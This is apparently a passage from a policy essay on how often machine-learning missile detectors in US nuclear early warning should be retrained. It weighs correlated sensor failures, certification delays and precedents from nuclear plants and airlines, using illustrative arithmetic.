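If both detectors mark an event as unfamiliar, it could be a new missile or a new space rocket. For a rough estimate, suppose each detector flags a third of new types and wrongly flags one familiar launch in 100, and that the two flags are independent for any given launch. Suppose also that new missiles make up 29 percent of attacks, as before, and new rockets make up 1 percent of harmless launches. In the invented crisis, where one launch in 1,000 is an attack, two flags would raise the probability of attack from 0.1 percent to about 3 percent. That is high enough to investigate but far too low for high confidence that the event is an attack.

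Investigating a radar flag would be difficult because, in Blair's timeline, it would arrive only two to seven minutes before the president's order. An infrared flag could arrive much earlier, and it would be more useful if it triggered a specific action. For example, the radar crew could search the whole sky instead of only the predicted path, and staff could stop treating a lack of radar detections as reassuring.

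Commanders would also have to decide in advance how the both-sensors rule treats a detector that declines to judge. If they count "unfamiliar" as no indication of attack, a new missile could still block the high-confidence assessment, and the system would miss the attack. If they count it as an indication, a new space rocket could cause a false alarm. Hayes reports that when Missile Warning Center staff verify regional launches, they are to give users a "worst case" scenario along with any information they know to be false. Staff with that habit might well prefer to count "unfamiliar" as an indication. Commanders could instead leave the flag out of the rule and show it to officers as a reason to distrust both verdicts. This seems the safest of the three options, though it adds another ambiguous signal for people who have only minutes to decide.

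### Is different physics itself evidence of independence?

Planners don't need a test to know that sunlight on clouds won't produce a radar echo. If a physical cause affects only one sensor, the resulting errors should be independent, and planners can multiply the two error rates. Turner calculated the benefit of requiring agreement among three hypothetical independent warning systems, each with two false warnings a year. If any one of them could trigger a warning, there would be six false warnings a year. Requiring two to agree would cut that to one in 31 years, and requiring all three would cut it to one in 24,000 years. But he warned that different systems' false detections might not be independent, and that interpreting matched reports depends on knowing how often the systems err together.

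Engineers have had the same argument about nuclear reactors, which often have two protection systems that measure different things. An article in NEI Magazine, a trade journal, describes a British case in which the main system supposedly failed once in 100,000 demands and its backup once in 10,000. If the systems were diverse enough to fail independently, both would fail together once in a billion demands. The British regulator questioned the basis for the two separate failure rates. The article adds that the combined rate would mean little if both systems relied on the same control rods, which fail far more often than once in a billion demands. A shared processing platform could have the same effect in missile warning.

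*A note on reliability estimation of functionally diverse systems* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 1999) makes the sceptical case most clearly. It imagines two shutdown programs, one that reads temperature and one that reads pressure. An emergency with unusual temperatures is likely to have unusual pressures too, so it may be hard for both programs to handle. A plume and a radar track are related in the same way, since both come from one missile. The paper recommends using different inputs but concludes that an assessor must then measure the dependence between the programs' failures, which seems about as difficult as testing the whole system from scratch.

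American reactor rules are similar. They require designers to use techniques such as functional diversity where practical. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance in *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) says that only fairly simple digital systems can be fully tested. It also says that a published method for scoring diversity "has not been benchmarked" and should not be the sole basis for judging a design adequate.

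The optimists seem right about false alarms that start in the background, such as sun glint in the infrared or the moon echoes of 1960 on radar. For these, the sensors' different physics is good evidence that they would fail independently. Engineers can check whether each known cause could affect both sensors. Most couldn't, although aurora can disturb both. Different physics is much weaker evidence of independence when the error comes from the object itself or from the training data, as with an unannounced space rocket or a missile that both teams simulated from the same wrong estimate. Missed attacks by new missiles are mainly errors of this second kind.

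Test results may not settle the disagreement, because the tests are small enough for prior opinions to dominate. In their 2002 example, Littlewood and colleagues analysed the same record, 10,000 emergencies without a joint failure, from two starting assumptions. An assessor who began by treating every rate of joint failure as equally likely ended with a median estimate of 5 in 100,000. One who began fairly sure that about half of the better channel's failures would be joint ended with a median of 19 in 100,000. A test on 30 missile types would leave even more room for disagreement.

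Evidence about old missiles doesn't establish that the two detectors will fail independently on a new one, so sceptics could reasonably insist on a new demonstration each time the threat changes. But the demonstration would need infrared and radar data on the new missile, and engineers who had those data could use them to retrain both detectors. Until the data exist, it is prudent to assume that a new missile might defeat both.

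## Does the second sensor justify retraining less often?

Getting a retrained missile detector approved for nuclear warning probably takes much longer than the retraining itself, and it occupies test teams and warning crews who have other work. Each new version may also contain a fault that the old one did not have. If the second sensor makes an outdated detector less dangerous, the Space Force could reasonably want to retrain less often.

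### What a new version has to pass

The rules for nuclear warning software are public in outline, but most of the details are not. Under the 2011 Strategic Command instruction that Hayes analysed, office J65 certifies satellite data for use in ITW/AA. Another office keeps "strict control" over the system's design and procedures, partly through Configuration Control Boards, the usual military bodies for approving hardware and software changes. Hayes sees this as a way to stop uncoordinated changes from undermining the mission.

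Strategic Command seems to certify sensors and software together. SatNews' *SBIRS' Strategic Certification* (2008) reported that the command had certified the first SBIRS sensor along with its ground system. If they are certified together, new detection software might require recertification even when the satellite hasn't changed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 5119.01C* (2007), an instruction on the nuclear command system, also calls for improvements through "proven technology". That favours an old detector over its replacement, at least until an adversary fields a missile that the old one wasn't trained on.

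The U.S. Space Force's *System Acceptance* (2025) gives more detail, although it covers the service's systems in general and not ITW/AA in particular. A significant change goes through roughly these steps:

1. Testers check that the new version meets its requirements.
2. A commander decides whether to field it.
3. The operating unit uses it for a trial period, with procedures for falling back on the old version.
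4. A commander accepts it, accepts it with conditions, or rejects it.

For a low-risk change, the trial may last only 72 hours. Routine maintenance that preserves the system's established performance, such as a software patch, needs no acceptance decision.

Retraining could count as either a new capability or maintenance. Teaching a detector to recognise a new missile adds a capability, so it would presumably need a decision. Readjusting the detector after a satellite's background readings have drifted only restores what it could do before, so officials might treat that as maintenance. The two updates could therefore face very different delays, even if they change the same numbers in the same program.

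### How long approval takes

None of the public examples involves retraining a detector, and several included new hardware, so they give only a rough idea of the time needed.

*SBIRS High*, a report by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), describes the 2016 tests of a major new version of the SBIRS ground software. The contractor and the programme office tested it from 30 January to 17 May, and Air Force testers from 12 June to 30 August. During the Air Force tests, the old system kept running while the new one processed real events, simulated satellite data and recordings of past events. Buckley Space Force Base announced that officials expected acceptance in November, and SatNews (2016) reported the acceptance in early December. Testing and acceptance took about ten months in total.

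The radars took longer to upgrade. In *Missile warning radars see modern equipment installed*, Newell dates the requirement for new computers to 2009 and the programme to 2012. The Air Force accepted the first upgraded radar in June 2019, after a 30-day trial. The contract for five radars was worth $329 million. Part of the difficulty was that a warning radar can't shut down for long, so contractors had to build a switch that let crews move quickly between the old and new equipment.

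Urgency can speed up software upgrades, but only to a point. *PEO Digital sharpens picture for Cheyenne Mountain Complex* (Newell) reports that an emergency upgrade to the software that displays warning messages took 18 months and $3.2 million. Raytheon built it in ten months and shortened some of the slower operational checks to do so.

Updates may soon become more routine. DefenseScoop's *Space Force embraces incremental approach to fielding new missile warning ground segment* (2025) reported plans to upgrade FORGE, the new infrared ground system, at least once a year. SatNews (2024) described a SBIRS release that lets engineers make repeated security updates without interrupting operations.

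If the Space Force tests a new release every year anyway, including a retrained detector might add little to the cost. Retraining every three years would then save much less than the older projects suggest.

### How often would both detectors be stale at once?

Safety engineers have a formula for equipment that can break without anyone noticing until the next test, such as a backup pump. Suppose failures arrive at a steady rate of λ a year and engineers test the pump every T years. The chance of a failure between two tests is about λT. On average it happens halfway through the interval, so the pump then stays broken for half the interval. The share of time that it is broken is therefore about

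λT ÷ 2.

For a detector, going stale takes the place of breaking down, and retraining takes the place of the test.

With two detectors that go stale independently, the chance that both are stale t years after their last update is about (λt)². Averaged over the whole interval, this comes to (λT)² ÷ 3. Some causes make both stale at once, however. If these make up a share β of each detector's failures, the pair is jointly stale for about

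((1 − β)λT)² ÷ 3 + βλT ÷ 2

of the time. The second term has the same form as the formula for one detector, because a second detector gives no protection against a cause that affects both.

Suppose each detector goes stale once in ten years on average, so λ is 0.1. A single detector retrained every year is then stale 5 percent of the time. The last column of the table shows how long engineers could wait between updates before both detectors were stale 5 percent of the time.

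| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both stale, retrained yearly | Both stale, retrained every three years | Interval at which both are stale 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 3.0% | 3.9 years |
| 0.1 | 0.8% | 3.9% | 3.5 years |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 6.0% | 2.6 years |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 8.3% | 1.9 years |

The best quantitative support for slower retraining is that, if few failures have a common cause, two detectors retrained every three years are both stale at the same time less often than a single detector retrained every year is stale. This advantage disappears when β, the fraction of failures with a common cause, reaches about 0.21.

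For duplicated hardware, engineers often use a β between 0.01 and 0.1. Nobody has published a value for missile detectors, and the evidence on correlated failures gives little reason to assume β would be that low for new missiles. In the invented test on hidden missile types, five of each detector's nine misses were shared, which would correspond to a β of about one half.

The comparison with a single detector also makes less frequent retraining look better than it should, because the United States already has two types of sensor. The practical choice is between the second and third columns. Updating every three years instead of every year multiplies the time both detectors are stale at once by nine if β is zero, and by 3.6 if β is 0.3.

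### Missed attacks get no such relief

Under the both-sensors rule, one good detector is enough to block a false alarm, so staleness matters for false alarms only when both detectors are stale. Recognising an attack takes two good detectors, and if they go stale independently, at least one is stale about 10 percent of the time with yearly updates and 27 percent of the time with updates every three years.

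The next table combines these shares with the error rates from the earlier example and again assumes 1,000 harmless launches a year. It uses the error rates for correlated failures when a common cause has made both detectors stale.

| Detectors and schedule | Average time between false alarms | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One detector, yearly | 8 months | 3% |
| Pair, yearly, β = 0 | 460 years | 7% |
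| Pair, every three years, β = 0 | 160 years | 12% |
| Pair, yearly, β = 0.3 | 13 years | 6% |
| Pair, every three years, β = 0.3 | 4 years | 11% |

If the two sensors fail independently, false alarms remain extremely rare even with less frequent retraining. If β is 0.3, they are about 40 times as frequent, but still rarer than with a single detector, which raises about one false alarm a year even when newly trained.

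Missed attacks nearly double with the longer interval, whatever the value of β. With a three-year interval, the system fails to confirm one attack in nine, but a planner who looked only at false alarms could still consider it safe. More sensitive thresholds would prevent some of these misses, but few of those caused by a missile that looks harmless.

### What the formula leaves out

Pumps wear out at a fairly steady rate, but new missiles enter service irregularly. Several countries might field new types within a year or two, after a decade with hardly any. A single new missile can also make both detectors stale on the same day. The formula can account for that only through β, which someone has to estimate before the missile exists.

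An average over time may be the wrong measure if an adversary can choose when to attack. With β at 0.3, the probability that both detectors are stale just before a three-yearly update is about 13 percent, more than twice the average. An adversary who knew the schedule could also introduce a new missile just after an update and have almost three years to use it.

A detector may lose accuracy gradually, but the formula treats it as either fresh or stale. Retraining also can't teach a detector about a missile for which engineers have no data, although the formula assumes that retraining always makes it fresh again.

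Approval time is missing too. By the time a new version enters service, its training data may already be a year old. If engineers fix the training data L years before the new version goes into use, a detector is stale for about

λ × (T ÷ 2 + L)

of the time. With yearly updates and a year's delay, that comes to 15 percent. Updating only every two years, but with a three-month delay, gives 12.5 percent. Faster approval could therefore do more good than more frequent retraining, and it would reduce missed attacks as well as false alarms.

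### When updates do more harm than good

Supporters of slower retraining can point out that the formula also treats updates as harmless. Suppose a share q of them introduce a serious fault that survives testing and lasts d years before anyone corrects it. The detector is then faulty for about qd ÷ T of the time and stale for about λT ÷ 2. If both conditions are equally harmful, the best interval is

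T = √(2qd ÷ λ).

If one update in ten introduces a fault that lasts six months, the best interval is one year. Three years would be best only if nine updates in ten introduced such a fault, or if a fault were nine times as harmful as staleness. A fault could be that harmful, because it could cause false alarms on familiar launches, which happen far more often than launches of new missiles. Work on a warning system can cause false alarms, as it did at NORAD in November 1979 during a test of new computers.

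Training a learned detector on new examples can make it worse at recognising old ones, so an update that adds a glide vehicle might degrade performance on an ordinary missile. Engineers can check for this by replaying recordings of every missile the old version recognised, much as the Air Force replayed past events in 2016. The test would take fairly little effort, and it would reduce q without lengthening the interval.

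Testers would also need a standard of comparison that allows a retrained detector to differ from its predecessor. SatNews' *SSC achieves operational acceptance of OPIR Battlespace Awareness Center OBAC on FORGE* (2024) reports that the first part of FORGE "performed in family with the legacy system", which is a sensible requirement for a system that is supposed to do the same job. A retrained detector, however, should agree with its predecessor on familiar missiles but disagree on the new one, so a test that penalised every difference would reject the improvement.

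A live trial itself carries some risk. In the trial of the first SBIRS satellite in geosynchronous orbit, operators were to feed its live data into the operational warning networks before Strategic Command had accepted the satellite, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inching Closer to Real-World Operations*. Running a new detector alongside the old one, without sending the new one's output to the warning centre, would avoid most of that risk.

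### How power plants and airlines rely on a second system

US nuclear power plants depend on pairs of backups that may share a fault, such as the emergency diesel generators that power safety equipment if the grid fails. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's standard technical specifications, a plant with one of its two generators out of action generally must restore it within 72 hours or begin shutting down. If both are out, the plant has two hours to restore one. The second generator gives the plant more time for repairs, but only a few days.

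Within 24 hours of finding one generator out of action, the operators must also establish that the other doesn't have the same problem, or start it to make sure it works. The commission's Regulatory Guide 1.177 follows the same logic in its risk calculations. Taking a component out of service for planned maintenance gives no new reason to doubt its twin, but if the component has failed, analysts must allow for a higher chance that the twin has failed too.

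The equivalent in missile warning would be to test the radar detector on a new missile as soon as anyone discovered that the infrared detector didn't recognise it. Planners who accept the argument for slower retraining would tend to delay that test, because they would see the radar detector as a reason not to hurry.

Many plants may now lengthen the time between routine tests if a risk analysis that includes common-cause failures finds little added danger, but they must then monitor whether the equipment becomes less reliable. This is a respectable precedent for retraining detectors less often. However, the practice depends on records of how often such equipment fails, and a plant can test a generator by starting it. Warning staff have no comparable record of how detectors perform against new missiles.

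Airlines guard against a different danger, a mechanic making the same mistake on every engine. In 1983 an Eastern Air Lines jet flying from Miami lost oil from all three engines because mechanics had fitted a part to each one without its rubber seals. The crew restarted one engine and landed safely.

For twin-engine aircraft that fly far from any airport, Federal Aviation Administration rules now restrict work on the same essential system on both engines during one maintenance visit. If an airline can't avoid it, either a different technician must work on each engine or a second qualified person must supervise directly. In both cases, someone must test the result.

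### Updating the detectors alternately

The airline rule suggests that engineers should not update both missile detectors at once, because an error in a shared simulation or training tool could damage both. Alternating the updates would leave one older version in service until the new one had proved reliable.

Alternating the two detectors' updates also reduces the time both are stale, without requiring more updates. Suppose engineers keep the three-year interval but update the radar detector 18 months after the infrared one. If a common cause makes both stale, the next update restores one of them within at most 18 months, instead of at most three years. This reduces the share of time both are stale from 6.0 to 3.2 percent when β is 0.3, and from 3.9 to 2.3 percent when β is 0.1.

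That makes alternation the most attractive way to retrain less often. Even with β at 0.3, both detectors are stale at once less often than a single detector retrained yearly is stale. Alternation does little to reduce missed attacks, though, because each detector still goes three years between updates and, under the both-sensors rule, the system misses an attack if either detector does.

A strict rotation would make matters worse if engineers updating the infrared detector discovered a missile that was also missing from the radar detector's training data. They should then update the radar detector too, rather than wait another 18 months. They could still install the two updates a few weeks apart to limit the damage from a bad one.

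### Updating when the evidence calls for it

A fixed retraining schedule will update some detectors unnecessarily and leave others outdated for years. In *Do Global Forecasting Models Require Frequent Retraining?* (2025), Zanotti tested ten kinds of forecasting model on two large retail datasets and found that retraining less often preserved accuracy and reduced computation. This is some support for retraining less often when conditions change slowly. The support is weaker for missile detectors, because shops record sales every day, which soon exposes a failing forecast, and their customers are not trying to mislead the model.

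*When to Retrain a Machine Learning Model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that forecasts how a model's performance will change, accounts for the uncertainty in that forecast, and recommends retraining when the expected harm from errors justifies it. The method outperformed earlier ones on seven datasets. The paper also explains that detecting a change in the data isn't enough to decide when to retrain, because the change may not affect the model's accuracy and the decision depends on weighing the harm from errors against the resources needed to retrain. Nuclear warning has no agreed figure for that comparison, and a method tested on ordinary classification tasks can't supply one.

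A simple way to combine the two approaches is to update when there is evidence of staleness and keep a fixed interval as a backstop. Suppose staff notice half of all cases of staleness after three months on average, and scheduled updates every three years correct the rest. The results below are for one detector and leave out the approval delay, which affects every schedule.

| Schedule | Share of time stale | Updates in ten years |
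|---|---|---|
| Every year | 5% | 10 |
| Every two years | 10% | 5 |
| Every three years | 15% | 3 or 4 |
| Every three years, plus updates on evidence | 9% | About 4 |

The combined schedule requires fewer updates than updating every two years and leaves the detector stale less often. Its effectiveness would depend on what evidence triggers an update. Disagreement between the sensors reveals a stale detector only when the other is still current, so it could help remove most of the first term in the formula for a pair but none of the second. With β at 0.3 and a backstop update every three years, updates triggered only by disagreement would reduce joint staleness from 6 percent to about 4.5 percent.

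When both detectors might fail in the same way, outside events are a better trigger for review than disagreement between the two. An intelligence report of a new missile, or a foreign test flight, could prompt engineers to examine both detectors even if they still agreed. If engineers waited for one to make a visible mistake, they would lose the benefit of that advance notice.

New satellites are an even clearer trigger for retraining, because the Space Force knows when it will launch them. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) reports that the Space Development Agency plans to contract for a new batch of tracking satellites every two years and to replace each batch about five years after launch. If each batch brings different sensors, an infrared detector that uses their data may need retraining about every two years, even with radar as a second sensor. Because the agency may not keep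 to that schedule, a launch is a more reliable trigger than a calendar date.

### The case for a longer interval

The case for waiting is strongest when an update addresses only false alarms whose cause affects one sensor, such as glints that only a new satellite picks up. The radar check should keep these false alarms out of a high-confidence assessment. Waiting until the next scheduled release would save a separate round of testing and avoid the risk of a hasty change.

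Even in this case, the glints could set off first alerts and give operators more false tracks to dismiss. If the glints were frequent, these alerts and tracks might justify an update long before false alarms in the final assessment did.

The financial case for retraining less often seems weaker. A system that may trigger a nuclear response can justify a few million dollars a year for testing. The radar programme spent much more, but that money paid for new equipment at five sites. Skilled testers and uninterrupted operating time are probably scarcer than money.

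### The case for leaving the interval alone

Even if the arithmetic about false alarms is right, one could object that the United States already depends on the protection the second sensor adds. It requires two sensors because one is not reliable enough for a decision about nuclear war. If planners then let each detector become less reliable because there are two, they count the same protection twice.

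Supporters of a longer interval can answer that a requirement for two sensors doesn't specify how good each must be. If the system gives one false alarm in 460 years with yearly updates and one in 160 years with updates every three years, both rates might meet a reasonable standard. This argument is right in principle, and nuclear plants use it to justify longer test intervals. But it requires a stated limit on false alarms and a measured value of β. With β at 0.3, the same change takes the system from one false alarm in 13 years to one in 4 years, and few people would say that leaves room for a longer interval.

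### The case for a shorter interval

If the concern is missed attacks, the second sensor is a reason to retrain more often. In the example, each detector would need an update every six months to keep the extra misses caused by outdated training as low as they would be with a single detector updated yearly.

Falcone recommends agile development for machine learning in nuclear command, meaning small, frequent releases instead of large, rare ones. Small changes are easier to test and reverse, so more frequent updates need not cause proportionally more faults.

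There are two good replies. First, more frequent updates help only if engineers have new data, and in a year without a new missile or sensor, an update might change very little. Second, a missed attack may be much less harmful than a mistaken launch, because submarines could still retaliate. Anyone who gives false alarms that much more weight could rationally accept a higher miss rate in exchange for fewer updates, but the second sensor would do nothing to offset the extra misses.

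### The margin may be gone when a crisis comes

The reassuring false-alarm figures all depend on requiring both sensors to agree. If staff accept a report from either sensor in a crisis, as Blair says Cold War procedures allowed, a false alarm from one detector counts even when the other detects nothing. At the error rates in the example, two detectors retrained yearly would raise about 0.24 such alarms on average during a 30-day crisis, compared with about 0.39 if they were retrained every three years. The longer interval, which seemed to do almost no harm in peacetime, would increase false alarms by more than half when leaders were most likely to believe them.

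Commanders could not rely on updating the detector once a crisis began. The Space Force's rules allow early use of systems still in development and rapid deployment to meet an urgent need, but the emergency upgrade at Cheyenne Mountain took 18 months. A crisis would also be a bad time to install a detector after shortened testing.

They could prepare for this by separating retraining from installation. Engineers would retrain both detectors whenever useful data arrived and run the new versions in the background alongside the old ones. Crews would keep using the approved versions until the new ones performed clearly better, then install them one at a time. A tested replacement would then be available before a crisis. Differences between a detector's old and new versions would also give staff evidence that the old one was outdated without relying on the other sensor, including in some cases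 where both approved detectors were wrong.

This would require fewer installations and interrupt the warning system less often, but it would take almost as much retraining and testing. It would also need a certification process that lets officials approve a replacement in advance, and no public document establishes whether ITW/AA has one.
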